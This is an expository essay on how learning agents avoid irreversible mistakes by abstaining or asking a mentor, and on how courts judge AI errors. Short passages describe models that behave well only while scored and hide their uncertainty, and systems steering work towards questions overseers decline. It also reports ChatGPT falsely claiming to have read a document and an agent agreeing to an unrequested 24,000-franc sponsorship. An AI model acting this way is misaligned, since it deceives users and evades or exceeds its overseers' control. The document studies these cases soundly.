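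## Does knowing its own ignorance keep an agent from irreversible mistakes?

Li and colleagues designed KWIK learning for agents that explore. Such an agent plans in the manner of Rmax, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002:

1. For each action in each state, the KWIK learner predicts the result or outputs ⊥.
2. Wherever the learner outputs ⊥, the planner assumes that the action will earn the highest possible reward from then on.
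3. The agent follows the plan that now looks best, which often leads to one of the unknown actions.
4. The agent takes that action, and the learner observes the result.

Suppose a cleaning robot can earn at most 1 point per step and has 1,000 steps left. It knows a room where it earns 0.6 points per step, so staying there is worth 600 points. It has never gone through the door at the end of the corridor, so the planner assumes that going through is worth the maximum, 1,000 points. The robot goes through, falls down a staircase that it can't climb and earns nothing more. The KWIK learner made no mistake, because it correctly reported that it didn't know what was behind the door. The robot fell because the planner responded to that report by assuming the best possible outcome.

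In the pharmacy example, when the learner output ⊥, a pharmacist checked the drugs before anyone took them. The robot has nobody to ask, so it can only find out the answer by taking the action.

The planner's optimism makes sense if the agent can recover from every error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that most theoretical guarantees for exploring agents assume this in some form. Some assume that someone regularly returns the agent to its starting point, or that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from the state it has already reached. By that measure, the robot at the bottom of the stairs is performing optimally, because no policy could get any reward from there.

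### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and his co-authors reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two untested actions. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other to a reward of 0. The agent can't undo its choice, and it has no information about which action is which.

Suppose the agent chooses the left action with probability q. Over T steps, it earns qT on average if Heaven is on the left and (1 − q)T if Heaven is on the right. The smaller of these is at most T/2 for any q, while the correct choice would have earned T. In at least one of the two worlds, the agent therefore loses at least half of the possible reward on average. More data would not help, because the agent has nothing to observe before the only choice that affects its reward.

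Knowing its own ignorance doesn't help the agent either. A KWIK learner would correctly output ⊥ for both actions, and the agent would still have to choose one. If it could wait instead, but got no reward for waiting, it would miss all the reward available in Heaven. The agent knows that either choice is unsafe, but however carefully it learns, it can't avoid the error without outside help or a further assumption.

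One possible assumption is that the agent has prior knowledge, such as exactly which actions are forbidden. But an agent in a new environment often lacks this knowledge, so its remaining options are to ask someone or fall back on a safe action.

### An agent that can ask a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) begins with an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, which the agent never sees. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities across rounds.

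As the number of rounds T grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe should approach the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help should approach zero. A low average risk per round is not enough, because a small risk repeated over a million rounds can make disaster nearly certain.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. To put numbers on their construction, suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern.

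An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds learns nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections. It has to guess in those sections, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. A wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million rounds is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. The class can have either a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force, or a finite VC dimension, provided the adversary cannot concentrate the inputs too narrowly.

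The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that imitates the mentor. Before taking the proposed action, it checks whether the mentor chose the same action on a sufficiently similar earlier input. If not, the agent asks the mentor. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this result to agents whose actions affect what they encounter next. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, nobody resets it, and it may never see the same state twice. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own when both start from the same state. They proved that the regret and the number of questions can both grow more slowly than T. Over a long enough run, the agent earns nearly as much per step as the mentor and asks questions on only a small fraction of steps.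 In Heaven or Hell, it needs to ask only one question if the mentor knows the answer.

The necessary length depends on n, the number of dimensions that describe a state. Both bounds grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring other factors, that allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10, so in the second case an agent might still ask about half the time.

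### When is a situation similar enough?

The similarity check works only under an assumption that Plaut and his co-authors call local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′, the assumption requires

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and L is a constant. In other words, the action that the mentor chose in a similar state must be nearly as safe here as the one the mentor would choose here.

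Without this assumption, any departure from the mentor's choice might be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, as in KWIK learning. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent that rarely asks the mentor for help cannot do this in general, even when the mentor's policy comes from a class of finite VC dimension and the inputs are well spread out.

Whether local generalization holds depends on how the designer describes a state. The 2025 paper gives the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3-millimetre spot and the other a 3.1-millimetre spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, size would be a poor measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place the two cases further apart. The assumption would then hold, but someone would have to find a measure that reflects the danger before the agent has encountered it. The agent needs only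 the distances between states, not the full description, though Plaut concedes that computing them perfectly is unrealistic.

The guarantee also depends on the quality and speed of the mentor. The agent's performance only approaches the mentor's, so the agent will be reckless if the mentor is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no nearly safe mentor exists for some use, it may be better not to use AI there. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, and if the agent has to do something while it waits, it needs a safe action to take.

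### An agent with only a safe action

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied an agent with no mentor. In each round, it either commits to a policy it learned earlier or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 points. Committing earns at most 1 point but can lose any number.

An automatic ferry might decide each morning whether to sail. It sails well in calm water. On rough days it can stay in the harbour, but then it learns nothing about how it would have handled the waves.

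Liaw and Plaut prove that such an agent has to consider how unfamiliar an input is before it tries anything. Suppose very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance from familiar conditions infinite. Then, for some reward functions, committing in the first round whatever the input gives infinite expected regret, where regret is the shortfall compared with making the best choice in every round. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, so they would fail in this way.

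But caution cannot always keep regret low. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and every input lies 1,000 units from familiar conditions. In one world, committing always earns 1 point. In another, it earns 1 point minus 1 for each unit of distance from familiar conditions. An agent that never commits misses 1,000 points in the first world, and one that commits even once loses 999 points in the second, so no algorithm can do well in both.

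For less extreme inputs, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that works as follows:

- It sets a boundary at a distance of ln T from familiar conditions and always abstains beyond it.
- It divides the inputs inside the boundary into small bins.
- It commits in each bin until the results show, with a margin for chance, that committing there does more harm than good. From then on, it abstains in that bin.

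The ferry would stay in the harbour on the roughest days. It would try moderately rough ones and give up those that went badly. For inputs with n dimensions, its expected regret grows no faster than the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and L is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. The first term covers the cost of experiments inside the boundary, and the second covers good opportunities missed outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both grow more slowly than T. The result depends on these assumptions:

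| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A safe action is always available | Every option may lead to disaster, as in Heaven or Hell |
| The existing policy does well in familiar conditions | The agent has no safe place to start, and the best choice may be to abstain forever |
| Rewards change gradually with distance, and the agent knows L | A disaster may lie right next to an input that went well |
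| Inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution | All the inputs may lie too far away to test safely |
| The agent can measure its distance from familiar conditions | It cannot tell which inputs lie beyond the boundary |

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With one dimension, L + σ² = 1 and constant factors ignored, the first term is larger than T until about 25 million rounds. An agent that always abstains misses at most T points, so until then the bound guarantees nothing better than always abstaining. A ferry that sails once a day would take about 68,000 years to reach 25 million rounds, though the algorithm may do better than its bound.

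The guarantee also protects less against irreversible harm as the planned number of rounds, T, grows. The boundary moves outward from 6.9 units for 1,000 rounds to 13.8 for a million. With L = 1, the agent may therefore risk losing about 7 points in a single round of the shorter run and about 14 in the longer one, because a longer run leaves more time to make up the loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in their model becomes tolerable if T is large enough. More time cannot make up for an irreversible harm such as drowning a ferry passenger. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future work could use states the agent can never leave.

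### An agent that didn't notice the change

Both guarantees require the agent to recognize unfamiliar situations. Plaut describes experiments on this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over gaps and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and by the end of training the agent collected it about 95 percent of the time. When researchers put the coin in random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. It had learned to go right, and nothing in its training had distinguished that goal from getting the coin.

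Plaut and his colleagues then let the agent ask a mentor for help, and the mentor played the rest of the level. As a baseline, they had the agent ask at the start of randomly chosen levels. Several standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than this baseline, including an ensemble of several networks and versions of SVDD, a method that checks how far an input lies from the bulk of the training data.

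Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked for help when even its most likely action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with the same small probability at every step. If that probability is 1 percent, an agent that finishes a level in 50 steps has about a 40 percent chance of asking at least once, while one that wanders for 500 steps has a 99 percent chance. Stuck agents therefore get most of the help.

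This works because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If touching the wall killed the character, help would often come too late.

Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those researchers usually test detectors on. Networks trained on the same levels may also agree for the same wrong reason, as the hypotheses did in the bar with two instigators. The language-model agents that quit risky tasks had more information, since they could read that a note contained two Bitcoin addresses.

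The CoinRun results come from one game, and Plaut supervised the experiments he summarizes. The later of the two papers was still under review when he wrote. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

### Asking a person instead of exploring

Researchers had proposed using ⊥ to prevent catastrophes well before these theorems. Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) argued in *Reliable prediction* that ordinary learning guarantees are too weak when one wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe and new data may not resemble the training data. She imagined a system that predicts how a person would answer yes/no questions and asks the person whenever its prediction might be unreliable.

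She illustrated KWIK learning with 100 "experts", at least one of which makes good predictions. The system collects each expert's estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. If the experts that have done well so far agree to within ε, the system gives one of their estimates. Otherwise it asks the person and uses the answer to reward or penalize the experts. With ε = 0.1, the system would answer if the estimates were 0.90 and 0.95, but would ask the person if they were 0.90 and 0.40.

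In Taylor's proposal, an agent that doesn't know asks a person, whereas an Rmax agent tries an untested action. Asking is much safer, provided the person knows the answer and can give it in time. But Taylor noted that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or linear predictors, and a system that predicts human judgment would probably be far more complicated.

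In *Handling adversarial errors*, an undated Arbital post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects learners to keep making some errors after training, perhaps at the worst possible moment. He favors building systems that can survive a few errors even if an adversary chooses the timing, because he sees little promise in abandoning supervised learning or in understanding it well enough to control when errors occur.

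He also shows that a system can give many wrong answers even when its mistake bound is low. Suppose a system has to say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. A checking procedure asks the same question about each half of the range and tests whether the answers are consistent. It then picks one half at random and repeats the process until it reaches a single number, which a person checks.

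If the system wrongly treats 1 as prime but is otherwise consistent, its answers agree with one another but the total is wrong. The check has a 1-in-8,000 chance of ending at the number 1, so the system gives about 8,000 wrong answers on average before it learns from a counted mistake. The learners that Sayedi and colleagues studied avoid this problem because they see the correct answer in every round.

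Christiano also considers errors that a model makes on purpose. Developers who keep whichever model scores best in training might select one that behaves well only while its survival depends on its score. He calls this scenario somewhat outlandish. Such a model could also hide its uncertainty. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably do this, and he means asking for help to be part of training, not a way to catch such agents later.

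Christiano argues that with continued feedback, a better-behaved model would eventually replace the bad one. This works only if the system survives the errors made before then. If a single output could do irreversible harm, the designer would have to limit what any one output can do, or have someone check each output first.

### Can oversight abstain?

A person who checks an AI system's work may also need to abstain, or to use a method that can. Scalable oversight is the attempt to judge AI behaviour that people cannot reliably judge unaided, for example by having AI systems debate each other. In *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this. One reason to abstain is that an adversarial question might also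 influence the overseer. AISI suggests developing "selective" versions of existing methods, such as selective debate.

Liaw and Plaut's theorem covers a simpler problem, in which abstaining is always safe and the inputs come from a fixed distribution. An AI system under oversight might influence which questions reach the overseer. If it learned which questions the overseer declines, it could steer its work towards those.

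The effect of an abstention also depends on what happens to the work that wasn't judged. Suppose an overseer declines to judge a change that a coding agent wants to make to a hospital's software. If the change goes ahead, the abstention protects nobody. Blocking the change is safer if the old software can keep running, but then the overseer may never learn whether the change was sound. AISI raises the related question of how agents can pass on unsafe or uncertain items while the overseer still learns as much as possible.

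AISI also wants an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time even if the environment contains irreversible traps and lies outside the learner's hypothesis class. It proposes password-guessing games as a test. Heaven or Hell shows that no algorithm can keep regret this low in every such environment without help, so a solution would have to restrict the traps or let the agent learn about them without falling in.

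## How have courts and legal scholars judged machine errors?

To win a negligence claim in an American court, an injured person generally has to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the person a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. That breach must have caused a harm that the law compensates.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, and the customer takes them and falls ill. The pharmacy owes its customers a duty of care, and it may have breached that duty by letting the chatbot answer such questions without a pharmacist. But the customer must also show that more care would have prevented the illness. If the pharmacist on duty would have given the same wrong answer, the customer would have fallen ill even if the chatbot had abstained, and the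 claim fails on causation.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944, the Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. The man whom her owner employed to look after her had been away since the previous day. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He called the burden of that precaution B, the probability that the barge would break loose P, and the size of the resulting injury L. A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if

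B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He concluded that in a busy wartime harbour, it was fair to require someone aboard during daylight working hours.

Suppose a pharmacist's check costs $2 per question, the chatbot's answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and the average harm is $5,000. The expected harm is $5 per question, so the pharmacy should pay for the check if it would catch every harmful answer. But P × L must count only the harm that the precaution would prevent. If the pharmacist would catch only a third of the harmful answers, the check prevents about $1.67 of expected harm, which is less than its $2 cost. The burden also includes the cost of needless abstentions. If waiting for the pharmacist costs the average customer $4 in lost time, the total burden is $6, which is more than the $5 of expected harm that even a perfect check would prevent.

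A practical objection is that nobody knows these figures, and Hand conceded in a later case that they can rarely be measured. The main objection is moral. The formula doesn't account for who would pay for a precaution and who would be hurt without it, so it can excuse a company that knowingly endangers strangers because protecting them would be expensive. The same objection applies to Chow's rule in the case of the self-driving car. Judges often leave out the formula and ask the jury what a reasonable person would have done.

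### An abstention, then an invention

In May 2025, a Georgia court decided *Walters v. OpenAI*, which concerned an error ChatGPT made after it had abstained. Frederick Riehl edited a website about gun rights and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, which had just sued the attorney general of Washington State. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account of what happened, citing the chat logs. Riehl pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then started a new chat and gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint. It replied that it could not access the internet or read documents.

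Riehl sent the link again, without any other text. This time ChatGPT apologized, claimed to have reviewed the document and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. Riehl sent the link a third time and asked whether ChatGPT could read it. ChatGPT said yes and identified the accused treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host who had never been the foundation's treasurer and had no part in the lawsuit.

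ChatGPT's first reply was a correct abstention. When Riehl asked again, the version he was using still couldn't open links, and its statement of that limit was only a few lines earlier. The false summary was therefore avoidable in the strong sense, because the conversation already contained the information that made it unsafe.

Riehl had a copy of the real complaint and was sceptical from the start. Within about an hour and a half, he established that the accusation was false, and he never published it. The next day, he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which in Georgia requires a false statement about someone and at least ordinary negligence by its publisher.

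### The court's three grounds

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, meaning that she decided the case without a trial because the evidence left no material fact in dispute. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary of the ruling, describes three grounds:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of actual facts. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link, OpenAI had warned him about errors, and he knew the accusation was false.
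- **Fault.** Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", which means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.
- **Damages.** Walters testified that the output had not harmed him. He could not claim punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The judge found that there was no evidence OpenAI was at fault, and also that the company "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT", according to the order quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). She cited OpenAI's industry-leading efforts to reduce false output and its repeated warnings to users.

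Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because OpenAI knew that it sometimes made things up. According to extracts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge replied that such a rule would make a developer liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took". That would be strict liability, but Georgia's defamation law requires fault. A developer is therefore not negligent merely because it knew that its system would make some errors.

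### The missing evidence

In a Georgia defamation case, the standard of care is the skill and experience that members of the publisher's profession normally exercise. According to a Georgia decision cited in OpenAI's brief, the profession largely sets this standard itself, and an expert normally provides the proof of it. Walters offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have followed, or that OpenAI failed to follow them.

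OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, reported that a developer cannot feasibly monitor the factual accuracy of output that a model generates within seconds, and that predicting and preventing every factual error is nearly impossible. Walters did not try to rebut him.

An expert for Walters might have replied that ChatGPT could have avoided this error without any fact-checking, by repeating its refusal when it received the same unreadable link again. The judge would then have had a specific precaution to consider, and OpenAI could have argued about how reliably a 2023 model could follow such a rule and how many useful answers the rule would have blocked. Without that evidence, she could only weigh OpenAI's general efforts against a claim that nobody should release a fallible model.

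The finding of reasonable care also offers limited support to other developers. The judge held that the lack of defamatory meaning was enough to decide the case, so the outcome did not depend on negligence. The ABA Journal reports that she also held that OpenAI would have won even if it had been negligent, because Walters was a public figure and could not show actual malice. In addition, a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

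According to Eric Goldman's blog, the lawsuit was so weak that the opinion offers only limited insight into when developers might be liable. The blog also points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judges it, so it will probably always meet that standard. Smaller companies may find it hard to meet.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, takes a more favourable view. Its *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the ruling encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what they are told. That argument is strongest when readers are as cautious as Riehl was. Inforrm (2026), a blog on media law, doubts that courts can keep assuming such caution as people come to trust these systems and use them at work. The person whose reputation is damaged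 also has no control over whether readers heed a warning.

### A chatbot that contradicted its own website

A Canadian tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, had already reached the opposite result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the airline issuing the ticket. The reply linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that customers could not apply after travelling.

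Moffatt relied on the chatbot, booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the full price, and applied for the refund within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay it. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement. Moffatt also had to prove reasonable reliance on the statement and a financial loss as a result.

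Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. California has since passed a law against a similar defence. Under it, companies that develop, modify or use an AI system cannot escape liability merely because the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*).

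The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline did not explain why customers should trust a page on its website more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. The tribunal ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* |
|---|---|---|
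| Defendant | The developer of the model | The company that used a chatbot to serve customers |
| Claimant | The person whom the false statement described | The person who read it and relied on it |
| Did the reader believe it? | No | Yes |
| Loss | None | The difference between two fares |
| Evidence about the system | Unrebutted expert testimony for the developer | None on how the chatbot worked |

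The tribunal inferred a lack of care from the wrong answer. It heard nothing about how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and it did not say what a careful airline would have done. The question concerned Air Canada's own policy, and the airline had already published the right answer. It could have tested the chatbot against that page for very little money, or had it show only the link when a customer asked about refunds. These precautions weaken a possible objection that the ruling comes close to strict liability, though the tribunal discussed neither of them.

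In a message to a mailing list for private law specialists, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the *Moffatt* ruling a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. He still thought it worth discussing because he expected many similar cases.

Neither case involved physical injury. Inforrm expects the real test for defamation law to come from claims where people rely more heavily on AI output or where it spreads further. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over medical advice, filed in July and October 2026, but their allegations remain unproven.

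### Comparing injury rates

A court that compares a developer with a reasonable one must choose a standard of comparison. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, argues that reasonable human behaviour would set too low a bar, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. Comparing an algorithm only with other algorithms is often impossible because there are too few of them. Diamantis therefore proposes that an algorithm count as negligent if it causes injury more often than all the people and machines that do the same thing, taken together.

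Suppose people drive 900 million miles and have 1,800 accidents, while self-driving cars drive 100 million miles and have 100. The combined rate is 1.9 accidents per million miles, so a new self-driving system with a rate of 1.5 would pass. Years later, self-driving cars drive 900 million miles and people drive 100 million, with each group's accident rate unchanged. The combined rate has fallen to 1.1, so the same system would now count as negligent. Diamantis considers this an advantage because the standard rises as algorithms improve and spread.

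Under this test, abstaining would matter only through its effect on a system's injury rate, so a feasible option to abstain would not in itself be evidence of breach. Suppose the combined rate for advice about medicines is 20 injuries per 100,000 questions. A chatbot that causes 15 would pass, even if it could easily have cut that to 5 by referring the questions it was least certain about to a pharmacist. If it caused 25, it would fail, even if none of its errors came with any warning.

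Referring questions to a person can also distort the comparison of error rates. If a chatbot refers every difficult question to a pharmacist, its error rate falls because it answers only the easy ones, while the pharmacists' rate may rise because their questions have become harder. A court would have to compare answers to equally difficult questions, or the chatbot could look safer than the pharmacists without being more accurate.

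### Required safeguards

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for the design of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps and use tools such as email or payment services. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

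A developer would meet the standard by building in four kinds of safeguard:

- Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for the user's approval. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect other people, or have serious financial or legal consequences.
- When a user might base an important decision on the agent's advice, the interface shows how uncertain the advice is and where it came from.
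- During long tasks, the agent regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer, or the company that runs the agent, keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Pausing for approval is a form of abstention. If a developer could have made an agent pause before agreeing to the sponsorship but did not, the omission would be evidence of breach. Omitting a pause before a low-risk action, such as choosing which contact to email first, would not be. A user who knowingly switches off the approvals may share the blame, but Yao would not treat a general permission to act without approval as covering something like publishing false accusations. If an agent drifts towards a goal that nobody gave it, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

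An investigator can check whether these safeguards exist by examining the code, the interface and the records. Yao sees this as an advantage over asking a jury whether a model's output was reasonable. But a safeguard can exist without working. If an agent shows the same confidence beside every answer, its uncertainty display doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt. Yao acknowledges that users may start approving everything out of habit, and that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

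### Professional malpractice

Doctors and lawyers are liable for harm they cause by falling below the standard of a competent member of their profession. That standard often includes recognizing when not to handle a matter themselves. For example, a family doctor may be negligent for treating a condition that competent family doctors would refer to a specialist. Failing to abstain is therefore evidence of breach if competent members of the profession would have abstained.

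Professionals who use AI remain subject to this duty. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The court penalized the lawyers, who could have looked the decisions up. Yao argues that the developer's share of the blame in such cases should depend on what the system showed its users. If it presented invented decisions as retrieved documents with no indication of uncertainty, the developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it labelled them as unverified and displayed a warning to check them, the lawyers are mainly responsible.

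The standard is harder to apply to developers, because they have no licensing body and few settled customs. Georgia's test in *Walters* was still similar, because it relied on what members of the profession normally do. Such a test can protect a bad practice that everyone shares. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers build models that guess because the usual benchmarks reward guessing. If they are right, a developer whose model guesses may be following the custom of its profession.

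### Ordinary negligence

Outside the professions, custom carries less weight. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), which Hand also decided, two tugs without working radios missed weather reports that would have kept them in port, and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

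The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors apply ordinary negligence law to developers of foundation models, the large models that other products build on. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a guide for the research organization RAND, they argue that these developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care. Developers that neglect the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing and strong safeguards, may greatly increase their risk of liability.

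On this account, a developer's failure to include a feasible option to abstain would be evidence of breach, like the omission of any other precaution. The claimant would have to show that the system could have recognized the risk, that abstaining would probably have prevented the harm, and that it would not have withheld too many useful answers. The developer could defeat the claim by showing that preventing the error would have required the model to decline a great many questions that it would have answered correctly. Showing that competitors' models also guess would not be enough on its own.

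## Is an error negligent if the system could have abstained?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a workman who is mending a roof in a busy town and throws slates into the street without checking whether anyone is below. Suppose a slate injures a passer-by. The workman could have prevented the injury by looking, and nothing he knew suggested that the street was empty. Clarke's *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission* treats this as a typical case of negligence.

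A system that guesses when it could have abstained seems to be in the same position. The argument for calling its error negligent goes like this:

- The system could have abstained.
- Abstaining would have prevented the harm.
- The evidence did not support the answer.
- Giving the answer was therefore negligent.

Abstaining also requires less of a developer than most precautions, because the option is already built in. And the philosopher Alexander Guerrero defends a general moral principle that people should hold back when they are unsure whether an action will do harm.

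The first premise requires only that the error was avoidable in the weak sense, so it cannot distinguish negligence from strict liability. If a system has no way to abstain, the question is whether its designer should have provided one.

The second premise is often only partly true. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) distinguished between the damage from the barge's collision with the tanker and the damage from its sinking afterwards. Hand saw no reason to think that the men who adjusted the barge's ropes would have listened to its attendant, so the attendant's absence did not contribute to the collision. But the attendant would have noticed the leak, and two nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore recovered all of the damages for the collision but only two-thirds of those for the sinking. Similarly, abstaining prevents only harm that would not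 have happened anyway. It does not prevent the harm if a user who is told "I don't know" would have found the same wrong answer on another website.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the stakes. An answer with a 4 percent chance of being wrong has enough support for a photo caption but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that the benefit of abstaining outweighed the burden. The workman only had to glance down, but if the only way to protect passers-by had been to close the street for a week, throwing one slate might have been reasonable.

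### Chow's rule and the Hand formula

Chow's rule and the Hand formula both use this comparison, and they give the same threshold for abstaining. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability p. Compared with abstaining, a right answer produces a gain V and a wrong answer causes a harm H.

A system that abstains gives up a right answer with probability 1 − p, so the expected value it loses is (1 − p)V. This is the burden of the precaution, B in the Hand formula. The harm it can expect to prevent is pH, which is P × L. The Hand formula therefore requires the system to abstain when

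(1 − p)V < pH,

which is the same as

p > V/(V + H).

Chow's rule instead measures losses relative to a right answer. Abstaining then has a loss of c = V, and a wrong answer has a loss of L = V + H, because the user suffers the harm and misses the gain. The rule requires abstaining when p > c/L, which again means p > V/(V + H).

If a right answer is worth $10 and a wrong one does $90 of harm, the limit is 10 percent under both rules. Dividing $10 by $90 gives 11.1 percent, which is too high because L in Chow's rule must include the lost $10 gain as well as the $90 of harm.

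*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes a variant of the Hand formula used in some other common law countries. Courts there also consider the social utility of the conduct, U, so conduct is negligent only if P × L > B + U. The right answers lost by abstaining could count toward either B or U, but counting them toward both would excuse too many errors.

Both rules also allow the limit to change from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of abstaining as c(x), which can differ for each input x. Hand likewise observed that the danger from a barge varies with time and place and is greater when a storm threatens.

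### Whose probability, and which decision?

The two rules match exactly only if they use the same p. In Chow's rule, p is the true chance of error, though in practice a program has to estimate it. In negligence law, p is the risk a reasonable person would have recognized.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) illustrates the standard with *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837. A man built a haystack near his neighbour's property and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the fire spread next door. He said he had not been intelligent enough to recognize the danger, but the court held him to the standard of a reasonable person. Rane argues that developers cannot excuse a harm by saying that AI models are known to behave erratically.

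Suppose an assistant should abstain when the chance of error exceeds 10 percent. It estimates a 2 percent chance and answers, but the true chance is 30 percent, and ordinary testing would have suggested 25 percent. The assistant was right to answer given its estimate, but its developer was negligent not to test it. If no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, the developer was not negligent, even though a system with an accurate estimate would have abstained.

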